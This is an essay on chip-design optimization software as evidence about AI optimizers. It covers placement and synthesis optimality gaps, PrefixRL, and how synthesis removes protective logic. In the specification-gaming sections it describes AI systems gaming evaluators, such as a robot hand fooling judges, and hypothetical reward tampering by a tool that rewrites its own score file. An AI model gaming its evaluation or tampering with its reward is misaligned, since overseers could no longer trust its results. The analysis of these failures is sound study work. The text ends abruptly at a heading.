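# Chip Design Tools as Evidence about Powerful Optimizers with Narrow Goals

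## What chip design software optimizes, and what it would mean for it to misbehave

Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns a description of a circuit's behaviour into a manufacturable layout and checks the result. A modern chip can hold billions of transistors, far more than anyone could arrange by hand, so programs choose the logic gates, place them and route the wires between them. Most of these programs are optimizers, which search for a design that minimizes or maximizes a number called the objective function, such as total wire length. AI safety researchers worry about powerful systems that satisfy a stated objective in ways nobody intended, or that come to pursue something beyond it. Chip design provides several decades of experience with strong optimizers whose objectives concern only the circuit.

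Engineers designed circuits entirely by hand until about 1965. The first programs only copied hand-drawn components onto tapes for a plotter, according to *VLSI Physical Design* (Kahng, Lienig and colleagues, 2022). (VLSI, very large-scale integration, refers to chips with very many transistors.) In the 1970s companies such as IBM and AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote their own software to place components and route wires. Independent vendors followed in the 1980s, and software now automates the optimization at every step. OpenROAD, an open-source program that takes a circuit from gates to finished layout, can run without human intervention, and designers have used it for more than 600 layouts ready to manufacture.

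### One small block, from code to layout

OpenLane is a free package that chains open-source chip design tools together. Its beginner's guide, *Newcomers*, takes a block called pm32 through the whole process. The block multiplies two 32-bit numbers by shifting and adding, and it produces one bit of the answer per clock tick. It begins as two files of Verilog, a hardware description language, written at the register-transfer level (RTL). Code at this level specifies the registers, which hold bits from one tick to the next, and the logic between them. A person also supplies four settings: the block's name, the list of files, the name of the clock wire and a clock period of 25 nanoseconds. The clock period is the only speed requirement anyone sets. Default settings and data from the chip manufacturer fill in the rest.

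Logic synthesis comes first. The synthesizer takes the RTL and a library of standard cells, which are ready-made gates of known size and speed, and produces a netlist, a list of gates and the wires that connect them. *AutoEDA* (2025), a paper on running these tools with language models, describes the usual method. The program rewrites the RTL as a graph, for example one of AND gates and inverters, reduces the graph's depth (the number of gates a signal passes through in a row) and its delay, and then replaces the abstract gates with cells from the library. The netlist must compute the same function as the RTL, wherever the RTL specifies one. Nobody knows how to do this optimally. Held, Korte and colleagues, mathematicians whose software has helped design over a thousand chips, call the general problem "more or less completely unsolved" in *Combinatorial Optimization in VLSI Design*.

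The user partly decides what counts as the best design. Engineers judge a chip by its power, performance and area (PPA), and improving one often worsens another. OpenROAD's tutorial synthesizes a small circuit that computes greatest common divisors, which takes up 4,295 square micrometres when optimized for speed and 4,074 when optimized for area. The tutorial also warns that this saving may not last, because if the clock is tight, a later repair step will enlarge the design again to meet timing, whichever netlist it started from.

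The floorplan step comes next. It takes the netlist and fixes the outline of the block, the positions of its pins and a grid of power wires. People decide a good deal at this step. In VLSIDA's *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) Walkthrough*, for example, one line of a configuration file sets the share of the area that cells will fill to 55%, and the software sizes the area to match. The power grid has to keep the voltage drop along its wires within limits while taking up as little wiring space as possible, according to *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system of language-model agents that operate the design tools.

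Placement then gives every cell its coordinates. Held and colleagues write out a simplified version of the problem in full. The inputs are a rectangular chip area, some blocked regions, a set of rectangular cells, the nets (a net is a set of pins that a wire must join) and a weight w(N) for each net N. The task is to find a position for every cell, inside the area and without overlaps, such that the sum over all nets

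Σ w(N) · BB(N)

is as small as possible. BB(N) is half the perimeter of the smallest upright rectangle around the net's pins. If a net has pins at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4), the rectangle measures 3 by 4 and BB is 7. Short wires are good because long ones use more power and delay the signal. But computing the exact wire length is itself NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case, so the placer makes do with the rectangle, which never overstates the shortest possible wiring and sometimes understates it. The weights carry information about timing: a net on a slow path gets a heavier one.

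The multiplier's registers must all receive the clock signal at nearly the same moment. Clock tree synthesis builds a branching network of wires and buffers (small amplifiers) that carries the signal to the placed registers. The main constraint is a bound on skew, the difference in arrival time between registers. The tool that Held and colleagues describe minimizes the network's power within such limits. Routing lays out metal wires for the remaining connections. The router minimizes wire length, crowding and the number of vias (links between metal layers) while following the manufacturer's rules on width and spacing. For the greatest-common-divisor circuit, OpenROAD's router draws 5,680 micrometres of wire and 2,223 vias without violating any rules. VLSIDA's run of that circuit from code to layout took 33 seconds, including 27 seconds of routing.

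Kahng and colleagues put a timing check after nearly every one of these steps, and a design that fails goes back for repair or, in bad cases, to placement or synthesis. The check computes slack, the time by which a signal arrives before its deadline. One of OpenROAD's examples has two registers with five buffers between them and a clock period of 0.3 nanoseconds. The receiving register needs its data 0.155 nanoseconds before the tick, so the deadline is 0.145. The data arrives at 1.809, so the slack is −1.664 and the design fails the check. The repair command inserts four buffers, resizes sixteen cells and reports that it cannot fix everything. It does not find a way around the timing requirement. A person then relaxes the requirement by lengthening the clock period to 0.9 nanoseconds, and the same command succeeds with 0.019 to spare.

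The last step for the multiplier is sign-off, the final set of checks before manufacture. OpenLane tests whether the layout obeys the manufacturer's rules, whether its connections match the netlist, whether long wires could collect enough charge during manufacture to damage a transistor, and whether timing holds. It repeats the timing test under nine combinations of wiring and operating conditions. In the worst of them, with slow transistors at 100 °C and low voltage, the multiplier's signals still arrive 16.2 nanoseconds early. OpenLane then outputs a file of shapes for the factory's masks. Sign-off does not test whether the block multiplies correctly, and the guide notes that timing analysis "tells nothing about the correctness of that function".

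### The parts of an optimizer

*Optimized is Not Always Optimal* (Scheible, 2022) describes the common structure of design optimization programs. The solution space contains every candidate design the program could represent. Placing n cells means choosing n pairs of coordinates, so the space has 2n dimensions, and even a modest block has thousands. An exploration engine proposes candidates, and an evaluation engine scores them with the objective function. The scores guide the next proposals until time runs out or the result is good enough. Some methods instead calculate the optimum of a simple model directly.

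When there are several goals, a common approach is to add them up with weights, for instance as w_A · A + w_L · L for area A and wire length L. Constraints rule out some designs entirely. A tool's designer can often choose whether to make a requirement a constraint or a term in the objective. For example, a placer can refuse any layout in which cells overlap, or it can allow overlaps, add a penalty for them to the objective and remove any that remain afterwards. With a penalty, the optimizer may accept some overlap if this improves the other terms enough.

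The software computes its score from a mathematical model of the design problem, and the model always leaves something out. Scheible gives the example of a placer that treats nets as springs and cells as points. Unless a few cells are held at the edge, the global optimum is to put every cell in the same spot, because the springs pull them together. Commercial placers add terms and steps to prevent this. But a more detailed model takes longer to score, so the program can examine fewer candidates. Scheible argues that this trade-off limits the real quality of the design, and that faster computers can raise the limit but never remove it.

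AI safety researchers use a similar definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap does not qualify, even if it keeps water in well, because a human did the searching for a good design. By this definition, a placer is clearly an optimizer, but a program that only measures the gaps between wires is not.

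Some chip design tools produce designs, and others check them. In OpenLane, Yosys and ABC synthesize the circuit, OpenROAD's modules place and route it, and Netgen compares the layout with the netlist. The distinction matters because a tool that produces designs can finish running and still output a bad one. OpenROAD's tutorial runs a small processor core through the flow with a target clock period of 17.4 nanoseconds. The flow writes out its layout file, but the timing report then shows a worst slack of −0.99, which means the design misses its timing target. Scheible estimates that the cost of correcting an error rises about tenfold with each design step it goes unnoticed.

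Optimization and checking are not fully separate, though. OpenROAD repairs timing and also performs OpenLane's final timing analysis, so an error in its timing calculations could affect both. OpenLane runs two checkers for the manufacturer's layout rules, because each misses errors that the other catches.

### What would count as misbehaviour

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). In their standard example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

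To show that a design tool gamed its score, we need the score it was optimizing, a statement of the design's purpose that doesn't come from the score, and evidence that the design scores well *because of* the feature that makes it useless. Scheible's heap of cells meets all three conditions, since the overlaps are what make the wires short. It also shows that gaming takes no cunning, because a few lines of algebra can produce it.

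Several things that look similar don't count as misbehavior. If a router crashes, or puts a wire on the wrong layer because of a programming mistake, that is an ordinary bug, because the objective didn't reward the error. If a placer stops early and leaves wires 20% longer than they could be, its solution is poor and scores poorly. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a well-known list of cases, likewise limits the term "specification gaming" to clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely suboptimal. A design that looks bizarre but works perfectly doesn't count either.

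The last possibility is an unexpected strategy, a way of meeting the objective that the people involved did not foresee. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it depends on the observer. This makes surprise awkward to use as evidence, because old surprises look obvious in hindsight. The best cases are ones where somebody recorded their expectation or their surprise at the time. An unexpected strategy can be good or bad. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum with the flipped block at one end and, at the other end, Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts and helped win the game. They admit that they have no objective way to draw a line between the two.

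A system has a world-directed goal if it prefers some state of the world outside the design and acts to bring it about. A placer that shortens wires lowers somebody's electricity bill, but this effect is not its goal, because no term in its objective refers to the bill and it would produce the same layout if electricity were free. Evidence for a world-directed goal would be a system that acts outside the design, or accepts a worse circuit, to get some external result, and that changes its behaviour when the route to that result changes. Startling examples would be a placer that delayed its answer to keep its computer switched on, or a tool that rewrote the file holding its own score to keep the score high. Krakovna and colleagues call the second kind of interference reward tampering, and point out that an agent acting in the real world can potentially affect its task specification, which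 an agent in a sealed simulation cannot do.

### Five sources of a bad result

When a tool returns a high-scoring design that fails, the useful question is what someone would have to fix.

The tool may violate a requirement that nobody stated. The heap of cells is an example, because the spring model has no rule against overlaps. *Insights from Basilisk* (2024), which covers building a Linux-capable processor with open-source tools, describes a more realistic case. The synthesizer Yosys doesn't account for how many gates one wire has to drive, so it merges duplicate logic wherever it can and leaves single wires driving very large numbers of gates.

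The problem may be a false constraint, meaning a requirement that was specified but is wrong. The slowest path between two registers in the multiplier has 21.3 nanoseconds of slack against a 25-nanosecond clock, so it needs about 3.7 nanoseconds. If the real clock ticked every 2 nanoseconds and the engineer had typed 25 by mistake, the timing report would be just as clean, but the chip would fail.

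A different fault occurs when a proxy diverges from the goal. A proxy is an easy-to-compute measure that the tool optimizes in place of the quality people want. Placers, for example, use estimated wire length in place of final speed and power. *Insights from Basilisk* reports that OpenROAD's placer, without its special mode for routability, minimizes wire length and ignores local wiring patterns, which can pack some regions so tightly that they are hard to route. The length estimate may be accurate in such cases, but wire length is only part of what matters.

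An optimizer can also exploit errors in a model or simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. Similarly, if a chip design tool's table of gate delays made one cell look faster than it is, a good optimizer would tend to use that cell heavily.

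Finally, the evaluator itself may have a defect that the optimizer exploits. In another of their examples, human judges rated a robot hand on whether it had grasped an object, and it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. A chip version would be a testbench that passes any design that prints the right message. A testbench is the code that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This category overlaps with simulator errors, because a simulator is often part of the evaluator. As a working distinction, a case is a simulator error if the numbers about the circuit were wrong, and an evaluator defect if the numbers were right but the judgement based on them was wrong.

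Of these sources of failure, only the exploited evaluator is gaming by definition. The mistyped clock is not gaming, because an optimizer that exploited nothing would have failed in the same way. The other sources may or may not be gaming, depending on whether optimization pushed the search toward the gap or the search reached it by chance.

### What the tools could be evidence of

On a hopeful reading, chip design tools are a working example of great optimizing power that remains confined, because they search spaces no human could explore while their objectives remain the ones people set. They would then support a point that AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes about arguments that AI could end in catastrophe: the useful kind of goal-directedness may not be the kind that implies a drive to control everything.

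The sceptical reply is that the tools are too unlike a capable agent to show anything about one. Held and colleagues say that chip design problems can be stated mathematically far more exactly than many other practical problems. A placer does not represent its users or the computer it runs on, and it can only change coordinates, so it could not seize a server whatever its objective was. *Tools versus agents* grants that tool-like AI works well for finding a route between towns, but argues that an agent is much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments.

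Much of the disagreement depends on which failures were possible. Any program with a score can game it, so the behaviour of classical tools is evidence about gaming. Their lack of goals about the outside world is much weaker evidence, because they had almost no means of having such goals or acting on them. The newest systems are less limited. Li and colleagues' agents read the design tools' logs, work out why a step failed and issue commands through a live shell.

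## How far the tools surpass people and how far they fall short of the optimum

The hopeful reading of chip design tools assumes that they are powerful optimizers. Whether they are superhuman depends on whether the word means handling more parts than a person can, working faster, or finding better designs. The first two are easy to establish. Chinnery reports in *High Performance and Low Power Design Techniques for ASIC and Custom* that AMD synthesized its Jaguar processor core, which contains 1.25 million cells, in one piece, apart from a few custom memory blocks. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one application, usually with automated tools. In full custom design, engineers draw the layout transistor by transistor.) Chinnery puts the productivity of the automated flow at about sixteen times that of full custom design.

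Quality is harder to judge, because a fair comparison needs a block that people can also design well.

### Where people still beat the tools

In 2001, Chinnery, Nikolić and Keutzer reported in *Achieving 550 MHz in an ASIC Methodology* that good automated designs were two to five times slower than handcrafted ones. By 2013, Chinnery put the gap at less than a factor of two. The software accounts for only part of it. In Chinnery's breakdown, a typical automated design loses a factor of 2.1 in speed through its microarchitecture, which people choose, 2.0 through the manufacturing process and its variation, and 1.4 through floorplanning and placement. These factors don't simply multiply. In an excellent automated design, placement doesn't reduce speed, but it still raises power by about 10%.

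People keep their lead over the tools longest on datapaths, which are blocks that treat every bit of a number alike and so consist of many near-identical columns. Chinnery reports that a placer that minimizes half-perimeter wire length produces wires two to three times as long on these blocks as manual placement does.

*Quantifying Academic Placer Performance on Custom Designs* (Ward, Swartzlander and colleagues, 2011) measured this difference on two circuits based on real processor blocks. One rotates a 512-bit word by any number of places, and the other is built from AND and OR trees. Each has more than 130,000 movable cells. The team laid both out by hand and then gave the same cells to six academic placers. On the rotator, the best placer's wires were 1.45 times as long as the manual layout's, the worst placer's were 4.81 times as long, and two placers produced no layout. On the other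 circuit, only three placers finished, with ratios from 1.29 to 4.02. Most of these layouts also had overlapping cells, which the design rules forbid, so the placers did worse than the manual layouts even with more freedom in where to put cells.

The team repeated the test with more and more empty space, in case the blocks had been too tightly packed. With 28% of the area free, the best result on the rotator was still 11% longer than the manual layout and still had overlaps.

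*Quantifying Academic Placer Performance on Custom Designs* suggests that placers fall short because of how they simplify a circuit. Many first merge closely connected cells into clusters. They use only local connections to do this, so they often merge gates from neighbouring columns instead of keeping each column whole. Some also give very little weight to nets with hundreds of pins, such as a select line that crosses all 512 columns, although those nets could reveal the circuit's structure.

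These were academic placers, tested on a kind of circuit that people are known to lay out well. There is at least one counterexample. Engineers had originally designed a processing unit of the Cell chip mostly by hand, and Toshiba later rebuilt it with automated synthesis. Chinnery reports that Toshiba's version was 12.5% faster and 30% smaller than a custom version in the same 65-nanometre technology. But people contributed to this result as well as tools. The smaller area came from giving the block a square outline instead of a tall one, a choice that engineers normally make before the placer runs. Toshiba also used taller cells, double-width wires on the slowest paths and a mesh to distribute the clock.

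The tools seem superhuman in scale and speed, but superhuman in quality only on some blocks. People still design analog circuits largely by hand, and the best-known claim of superhuman layouts, Google's for its AlphaChip system, depends on which measures of quality one accepts.

### Placement problems with a known answer

Beating people is a weak test of a tool, since people may also be far from the best possible design. But nobody can compute the best placement of a large circuit. Kahng and Reda (2006), in *Zero-Change Netlist Transformations*, note that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a placement within a fixed factor of the best one.

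In 2003 Chang, Cong and Xie, in *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms*, got around this with PEKO (Placement Example with Known Optimal wirelength), a program that builds the placement before the nets. It sets equal-sized modules side by side in a block as close to square as possible, then adds nets one at a time, starting with those that have the most pins. For a net with n pins, it picks a module that has few nets so far, draws the smallest rectangle that includes this module and has room for n modules, and connects n modules inside it. It outputs the modules and nets without their positions, and a placer has to find a good arrangement from that list.

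If neighbouring modules are one unit apart, the half-perimeter of a net with n pins is at least

⌈√n⌉ + ⌈n/⌈√n⌉⌉ − 2,

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. Every net in the hidden placement has exactly this length. No other placement can shorten any of them, so none can have a smaller total.

The paper's example has nine modules in a 3-by-3 square, with six two-pin nets, two three-pin nets and two four-pin nets. A two-pin net joins two neighbours and has length 1. A three-pin or four-pin net fits in a 2-by-2 square and has length 2. The optimal total is therefore 6·1 + 2·2 + 2·2 = 14.

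Chang and colleagues copied the number of cells and the mix of net sizes from eighteen IBM circuits to make the benchmarks resemble real chips. They then made a second set with everything ten times larger, and ran three academic placers and Cadence's commercial placer, QPlace. The table gives each placer's wire length divided by the optimum.

| Placer | Average ratio, 12,506 to 210,341 cells | Average ratio, ten times larger | Larger circuits finished, of 18 |
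|---|---|---|---|
| mPL | 1.46 | 1.71 | 9 |
| QPlace | 1.84 | 1.88 | 16 |
| Dragon | 2.09 | 2.28 | 6 |
| Capo | 2.38 | 2.54 | 13 |

On the smaller set, the wires were on average 46% to 138% longer than necessary. The missing runs on the larger set ran out of memory or exceeded 24 hours.

Chang and colleagues admit that their benchmarks have several limits. All the modules are the same size, and every net in the optimal placement is local, whereas real circuits may also need long connections. The benchmarks also can't measure delay or how easily a router could wire the placed modules. *Quantifying Academic Placer Performance on Custom Designs* adds that the netlists compute nothing, and that one could argue no placer would ever need to solve them.

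Part of the gap may also arise because some placers have goals other than minimizing wire length. Adya, Yildiz and colleagues (2003), in *Benchmarking For Large-scale Placement and Beyond*, ran several placers on one of the PEKO circuits, with 15% of its area free. Capo spread the free space evenly to make routing easier, which lengthens the wires, while others packed the cells to the left.

That excuse doesn't apply to another test, in which Adya and colleagues gave the placers 100 cells connected as a ten-by-ten grid with no free space. The best placement is the grid itself, which anyone could see from a drawing of the connections, and its wire length is 184. Capo 8.6 found it, but the previous version of Capo produced a wire length of 267, and Dragon produced 293. On a 200-by-200 grid, no placer found the optimum, and Dragon's wire length was about two and a half times the optimum.

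The placer mPL 2.0 returned 168 on the small grid, which is lower than the optimum. The layout scored better than any legal one could because its cells overlapped illegally, by an amount equal to 22% of the layout area. This looks like a mild case, in a working placer, of the heap of cells that Scheible describes, but a clean-up step that failed for an unrelated reason would produce the same result.

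Kahng and Reda wanted a test with more realistic circuits. They ran a placer on an existing circuit and recorded the wire length, w₁. Then they changed the connections so that this placement kept the length w₁ and no other placement got shorter, for example by adding pins to a net from inside the rectangle it already occupied. They ran the placer again on the changed circuit. If it returned a longer result, w₂, it had missed a placement of length w₁, so its result was at least w₂ − w₁ longer than the optimum. The four academic placers they tested often failed to get back to w₁, and they did worse as the changes grew. The method gives only a minimum for the gap, and only for the changed circuit.

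### Synthesis problems with a known bound

PEKO prompted a burst of placement research. Cong and Minkovich (2007) report in *Optimality Study of Logic Synthesis for LUT-Based FPGAs* that the average gap on its circuits fell to about 20% within three years. mPL's results on more realistic IBM benchmarks also improved by 24%, so the artificial circuits had apparently exposed a real weakness. The paper then applies the same approach to logic synthesis.

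The circuits in this study are for FPGAs, chips that users can program after manufacture. An FPGA's logic is made of lookup tables (LUTs), and each table in this study can compute any function of four inputs. Synthesis still rewrites the logic first, but the mapping step covers it with lookup tables instead of standard cells.

Cong and Minkovich start from a small circuit with five inputs and five outputs. They use an exact solver to show that covering its gates takes at least seven tables. They then connect copies of it in layers, in a pattern for which they prove that the best mapping covers each copy separately, so two layers of five copies each need 70 tables. They call these circuits LEKO, for logic synthesis examples with known optimal solutions. The tools did well on them, with results averaging 15% above the optimum.

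In the second set, LEKU, Cong and Minkovich hide the structure of the 70-table circuit. They flatten it into a two-level form, roughly a long list of the input patterns that turn each output on, and then break the list up into simple gates. One version has more than a million gates, but it computes the same function, so 70 tables are still enough. An even smaller circuit might exist, so 70 is only an upper bound.

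On these circuits, two academic tools and the commercial tools of Altera and Xilinx produced results that were on average about 70 times as large as the known bound. On the largest test case, the results ranged from 72 to 504 times the bound, with an average of 256.

Cong and Minkovich built the core circuits by hand to defeat the tools' rules of thumb, and they say it isn't clear whether anything similar appears in practice. This result therefore isn't evidence of a 500-fold waste on ordinary chips. Every mapper they tried handled an 8-bit adder and an 8-by-8 multiplier optimally.

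In *The Observed Role of Structure in Logic Synthesis Examples*, Fišer and Schmidt identified the cause of this failure. They first reproduced it on the million-gate circuit with ABC, an academic synthesis tool. Repeating the mapping commands reduced the circuit to about 37,000 tables at best. They then used a different ABC command, which converts the circuit into a representation of its function that keeps little trace of the original gates, and rebuilds the logic from there. The result needed 102 tables, 1.46 times the bound.

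Fišer and Schmidt show that existing tools could recover the lost structure once somebody had removed the misleading structure, although Cong and Minkovich had concluded that they couldn't. The usual commands start from the gates they receive and improve them step by step, so they produce terrible results from a terrible starting point. Discarding the structure isn't a general solution, because the structure an engineer writes usually makes sense and a representation of the bare function can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. But Fišer and Schmidt expect the same problem wherever a person or a program produces a badly structured circuit.

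The factor of 500 therefore applies to particular sequences of commands, and for ABC another command cut the excess by more than half. How strongly a tool optimizes depends partly on who runs it. A language-model agent that chooses the commands, like the one Li and colleagues built, might get much more optimization out of the same software.

For real circuits, there are only a few partial measurements of the gap. Chinnery reports that choosing all cell sizes together, instead of making one greedy change after another as commercial tools did in 2013, cuts total power by 16% on average, so those tools were missing at least that much. Kahng (2021) points out in *Advancing Placement* that nobody knows the whole gap on real designs, and argues that the field is about as ill-informed on this as it was twenty years earlier. One reason is that customers want answers overnight and reviewers object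 to slow methods, so researchers combine fast heuristics and rarely learn what a much longer search would find. The tools also become erratic when users push them to their limits, and a tiny change to the input can produce a very different layout.

### A learned designer of adders

If the standard tools leave room for improvement, a better search should be able to find better designs. *PrefixRL* (2022) is a good test because it covers adders, which are among the most studied circuits.

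To add two numbers, a circuit has to work out a carry for every bit, and the carry into the last bit depends on all the bits before it. The circuit can find these carries by merging results from neighbouring groups of bits, and the order in which it merges neighbouring pairs doesn't change the answer. A network of these merges is called a parallel prefix circuit. The number of possible networks is enormous, and doing more of the merging in parallel usually makes a circuit faster but larger.

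*PrefixRL* searches adder designs with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program represents the circuit as a grid. At each step, a neural network chooses a merge to add or remove, and the training environment then makes any repairs needed to keep the circuit a valid adder. A synthesis tool turns each candidate into real gates, and the reward is the improvement in area and delay. The network learns without human designs to imitate.

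For the same delay, the learned circuits were up to 16.0% smaller than published designs for 32-bit adders and up to 30.2% smaller for 64-bit ones. They also beat a commercial design tool's adders. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reports that they were 25% smaller than those adders, at similar or better speed. NVIDIA, the chip maker behind the work, then put the circuits into its products, and its Hopper generation of graphics processors contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits.

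This is clearly better optimization than the existing tools offered, but it is weaker evidence of an unexpected strategy. *PrefixRL* includes a drawing of the learned circuits but doesn't explain what is unusual about their form, so it's hard to tell whether the program found a new idea or a very good arrangement of old ones. The set-up also left little room for cheating on correctness, because a circuit that gave wrong sums could not be a candidate, however small it was.

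NVIDIA has used reinforcement learning on standard cells too. Each new manufacturing process forces the company to redesign around 2,500 to 3,000 of them, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. The cell generator *NVCell* (2021) produced layouts no larger than an industrial library's for over 90% of single-row cells. Its successor, NVCell 2, by Ho and colleagues, produced layouts that passed the checks for 98.9% of the cells in a library of over 1,000, but only 13.9% of the cells were smaller than the library's versions.

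### What a weak optimizer can miss

How far a tool falls short of the optimum affects how much we can learn from its good behaviour. Suppose an error in a placer's model lets some bizarre layout score 2% better than any legitimate one. A placer that usually ends up 20% worse than the best possible score will probably never find that layout, so its users will see no specification gaming. A placer that always got within 1% of the best score would have to return the bizarre layout, because no legitimate one scores that well. The first placer's good behaviour therefore tells us little about how the second would behave.

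Even a weak placer runs into large loopholes, such as piling the cells in a heap. Decades of use have probably exposed most loopholes this large and easy to reach, but small ones, or ones that require rebuilding a whole circuit, could remain.

*PrefixRL* suggests that stronger search can make the errors in a simple score matter. Its learned optimizer designed adders that beat commercial ones, but when the search used a simple estimate of area and delay instead of the synthesis tool, the designs it favoured did worse after synthesis.

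## Logic synthesis and the behaviour a specification leaves open

*PrefixRL*'s search could make an adder smaller or faster, but it could not return one that gave wrong sums. Similarly, a logic synthesizer may make any change that saves area, time or power, as long as the netlist keeps the function that the RTL specifies. Sometimes it removes something the designer put there on purpose.

### How a synthesizer shrinks a circuit

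Boolean minimization replaces a formula with a shorter one that means the same. In the usual notation, ab means "a and b", + means "or", and a′ means "not a". The formula ab + ab′ is true exactly when a is true, so the synthesizer can replace it with a. Engineers often measure a formula's size by counting its literals, where each appearance of a variable is one literal, and this replacement reduces the count from four to one.

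The synthesizer also removes duplicate registers. If two registers start with the same value and load the same value at every clock tick, they always match, so it keeps one and uses it in place of the other. It also deletes logic that cannot affect any output, such as a counter that an engineer added for debugging and later disconnected.

Don't-cares, which are inputs or states for which the specification does not fix the output, give the synthesizer even more freedom. For example, a circuit that shows decimal digits on a display might receive four bits, which can encode sixteen values, but only ten of these are digits. The other six should never arrive, so the synthesizer can let the display show whatever makes the logic smallest.

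Designers rely on all of this. *SynCircuit* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70% to 100% of the register bits in a real design's code usually survive synthesis, so it is not unusual for a tool to discard a tenth of them.

### A lock with an unused code

A small lock controller shows how a don't-care can become dangerous. The controller is a finite-state machine, a circuit whose registers hold a code for the current state and whose logic computes the next code at each clock tick. It has three states: idle (00), check (01) and unlocked (10). When someone enters a password, it moves from idle to check. From check, it goes to unlocked if the signal p ("password correct") is 1 and back to idle if p is 0. Once unlocked, it stays unlocked until the signal L ("lock again") sends it to idle.

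Call the two bits of the code s₁ and s₀. The high bit of the next code must be 1 if the machine is in check and the password is correct, or if it is unlocked and nobody has asked it to lock. As a formula, this is

s₁′s₀p + s₁s₀′L′

which has six literals. But two bits allow four codes, and the lock uses only three. If the designer states that 11 leads back to idle, the formula stays as it is. If the designer says nothing about 11, it is a don't-care, and the synthesizer can shorten the formula to four literals:

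s₀p + s₁L′

Both formulas give p in check, L′ in unlocked and 0 in idle, so they agree in every named state. They differ only in 11, where the long formula gives 0 and the short one gives p + L′, which is 1 whenever L is 0. The low bit of the next code is 1 only when the machine goes from idle to check, so here it is 0. Whenever L is 0, the machine therefore goes from 11 to 10, which is unlocked, with or without a correct password. The formula that opens the bolt also gets shorter, from s₁s₀′ to s₁, so the bolt opens as soon as the machine enters 11.

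In normal operation it never does. But radiation can flip a stored bit, and an attacker can cause similar faults with a laser. If the high bit flips during check, the code becomes 11. The fully specified lock then returns to idle at the next tick, while the smaller one opens.

Specifying the fourth code is not enough to make the lock safe, because safety depends on the choice of codes as well as the logic. If the high bit flips while the lock is idle, the code becomes 10, and both versions open.

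### What happened to real controllers

Dunbar and Qu (2014), in *Designing Trusted Embedded Systems from Finite State Machines*, measured how often synthesis adds forbidden paths between states. They took 24 benchmark state machines with 4 to 48 states and removed a few transitions from each, so that some states should have been unreachable from others. Then they synthesized the machines with ABC and worked out everything the resulting circuits could do. In 20 of the 24, at least one state could be reached from another that should have had no path to it.

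Dunbar and Qu could reach the protected state without inducing a fault. They started each circuit in a state with no permitted path to the protected one and fed it up to 100 random inputs. Across the 20 circuits, an average of 63% of attempts succeeded. But Dunbar and Qu had created the specification gaps themselves, so the experiment shows how often a synthesizer fills a gap in a harmful way, not how often real controllers have such gaps.

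They also closed every gap by specifying all the missing transitions and unused codes, which increased area by 90% and power by 93% on average. Two of the circuits got smaller, however. A perfect minimizer would never produce a smaller circuit when given fewer choices, so this is another sign of how far synthesis tools fall short of the optimum.

In *Security-Aware FSM Design Flow for Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities to Fault Attacks*, Nahiyan, Farahmandi and colleagues (2018) studied deliberate faults in five controllers from a public library: three for cryptographic circuits (AES, SHA-256 and RSA), one for a memory and one for a MIPS processor. Their main attack runs the clock too fast or lowers the supply voltage, so that bits of the state code with slow logic keep their old values while the others update.

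In one version of the AES encryption controller, the state that waits for data has the code 100 and the first round of encryption has the code 011. If only the high bit changes late, the controller enters 111, which is the final round. It then signals that it has finished and stores the expanded key as its result, which could leak the key. In this version, 23% of the transitions were vulnerable to such attacks. In another version with different codes, none were, and a simulated attack failed.

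That attack relied on codes that people chose. In the SHA-256 controller, which computes a short fingerprint of a message called a digest, the synthesizer itself introduced a weakness. The controller has seven states and uses one bit per state, so 121 of the 128 possible codes are unused. After synthesis, the unused code 0000000 led to the protected state that publishes the digest, so an attacker could reach that state through a code that appears nowhere in the RTL.

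Nahiyan and colleagues then designed safer codes. One scheme reserves a bit for each protected state and keeps it at 0 before and after every ordinary transition, so a late update can't turn it on. With the new codes, four of the five controllers had no vulnerable transitions. The MIPS controller still had some, because the synthesis tool had introduced don't-care states. In this small sample, the usual human choices of code were a bigger source of vulnerability than the optimizer.

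### Three registers become one

Engineers who build electronics for space often use triple modular redundancy. *Partial TMR for Improving the Soft Error Reliability of SRAM Based FPGA* (2021) describes the method: several identical copies of a circuit feed a majority voter, which masks a failure in any single copy. For three registers a, b and c, the voter computes

ab + bc + ca

If all three hold 1 and radiation flips a to 0, the term bc is still 1, so the output is still correct. If each copy is independently wrong with probability e, the vote is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 0.03% when e is 1%. The advantage disappears if errors accumulate, so AMD, which makes FPGAs, describes correcting the flipped bits as well as voting among the copies.

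Now suppose a designer writes the three registers in RTL and gives the code to an ordinary synthesizer. All three load the same value at every tick, so the tool treats them as duplicates and merges them into a single register q. The voter becomes qq + qq + qq, which simplifies to q, so a wire replaces it. The netlist is smaller and faster, and it behaves as before in any simulation without faults. An equivalence checker accepts it too, because it also ignores faults. But the chance of a wrong output has risen from 0.03% back to 1%.

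Commercial synthesis tools aim to remove any redundancy in the logic, which Habinc treats as a standing problem in *Functional Triple Modular Redundancy (FTMR)*. Habinc proposes a way of writing VHDL, a hardware description language like Verilog, that reliably keeps the redundant copies.

Synthesizers can also add copies of a register. NASA's *Design Guidelines and Criteria for Space Flight Digital Electronics* warns that they often do this to speed up a circuit, since each copy then has fewer gates to drive. The tools add no logic to keep the copies consistent, so if radiation flips one of them, different parts of the chip receive different values for what the designer thinks of as one bit. A synthesizer may therefore delete copies that protect against radiation and add others that make its effects worse, all without changing the function that the RTL describes.

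### Countermeasures that disappear

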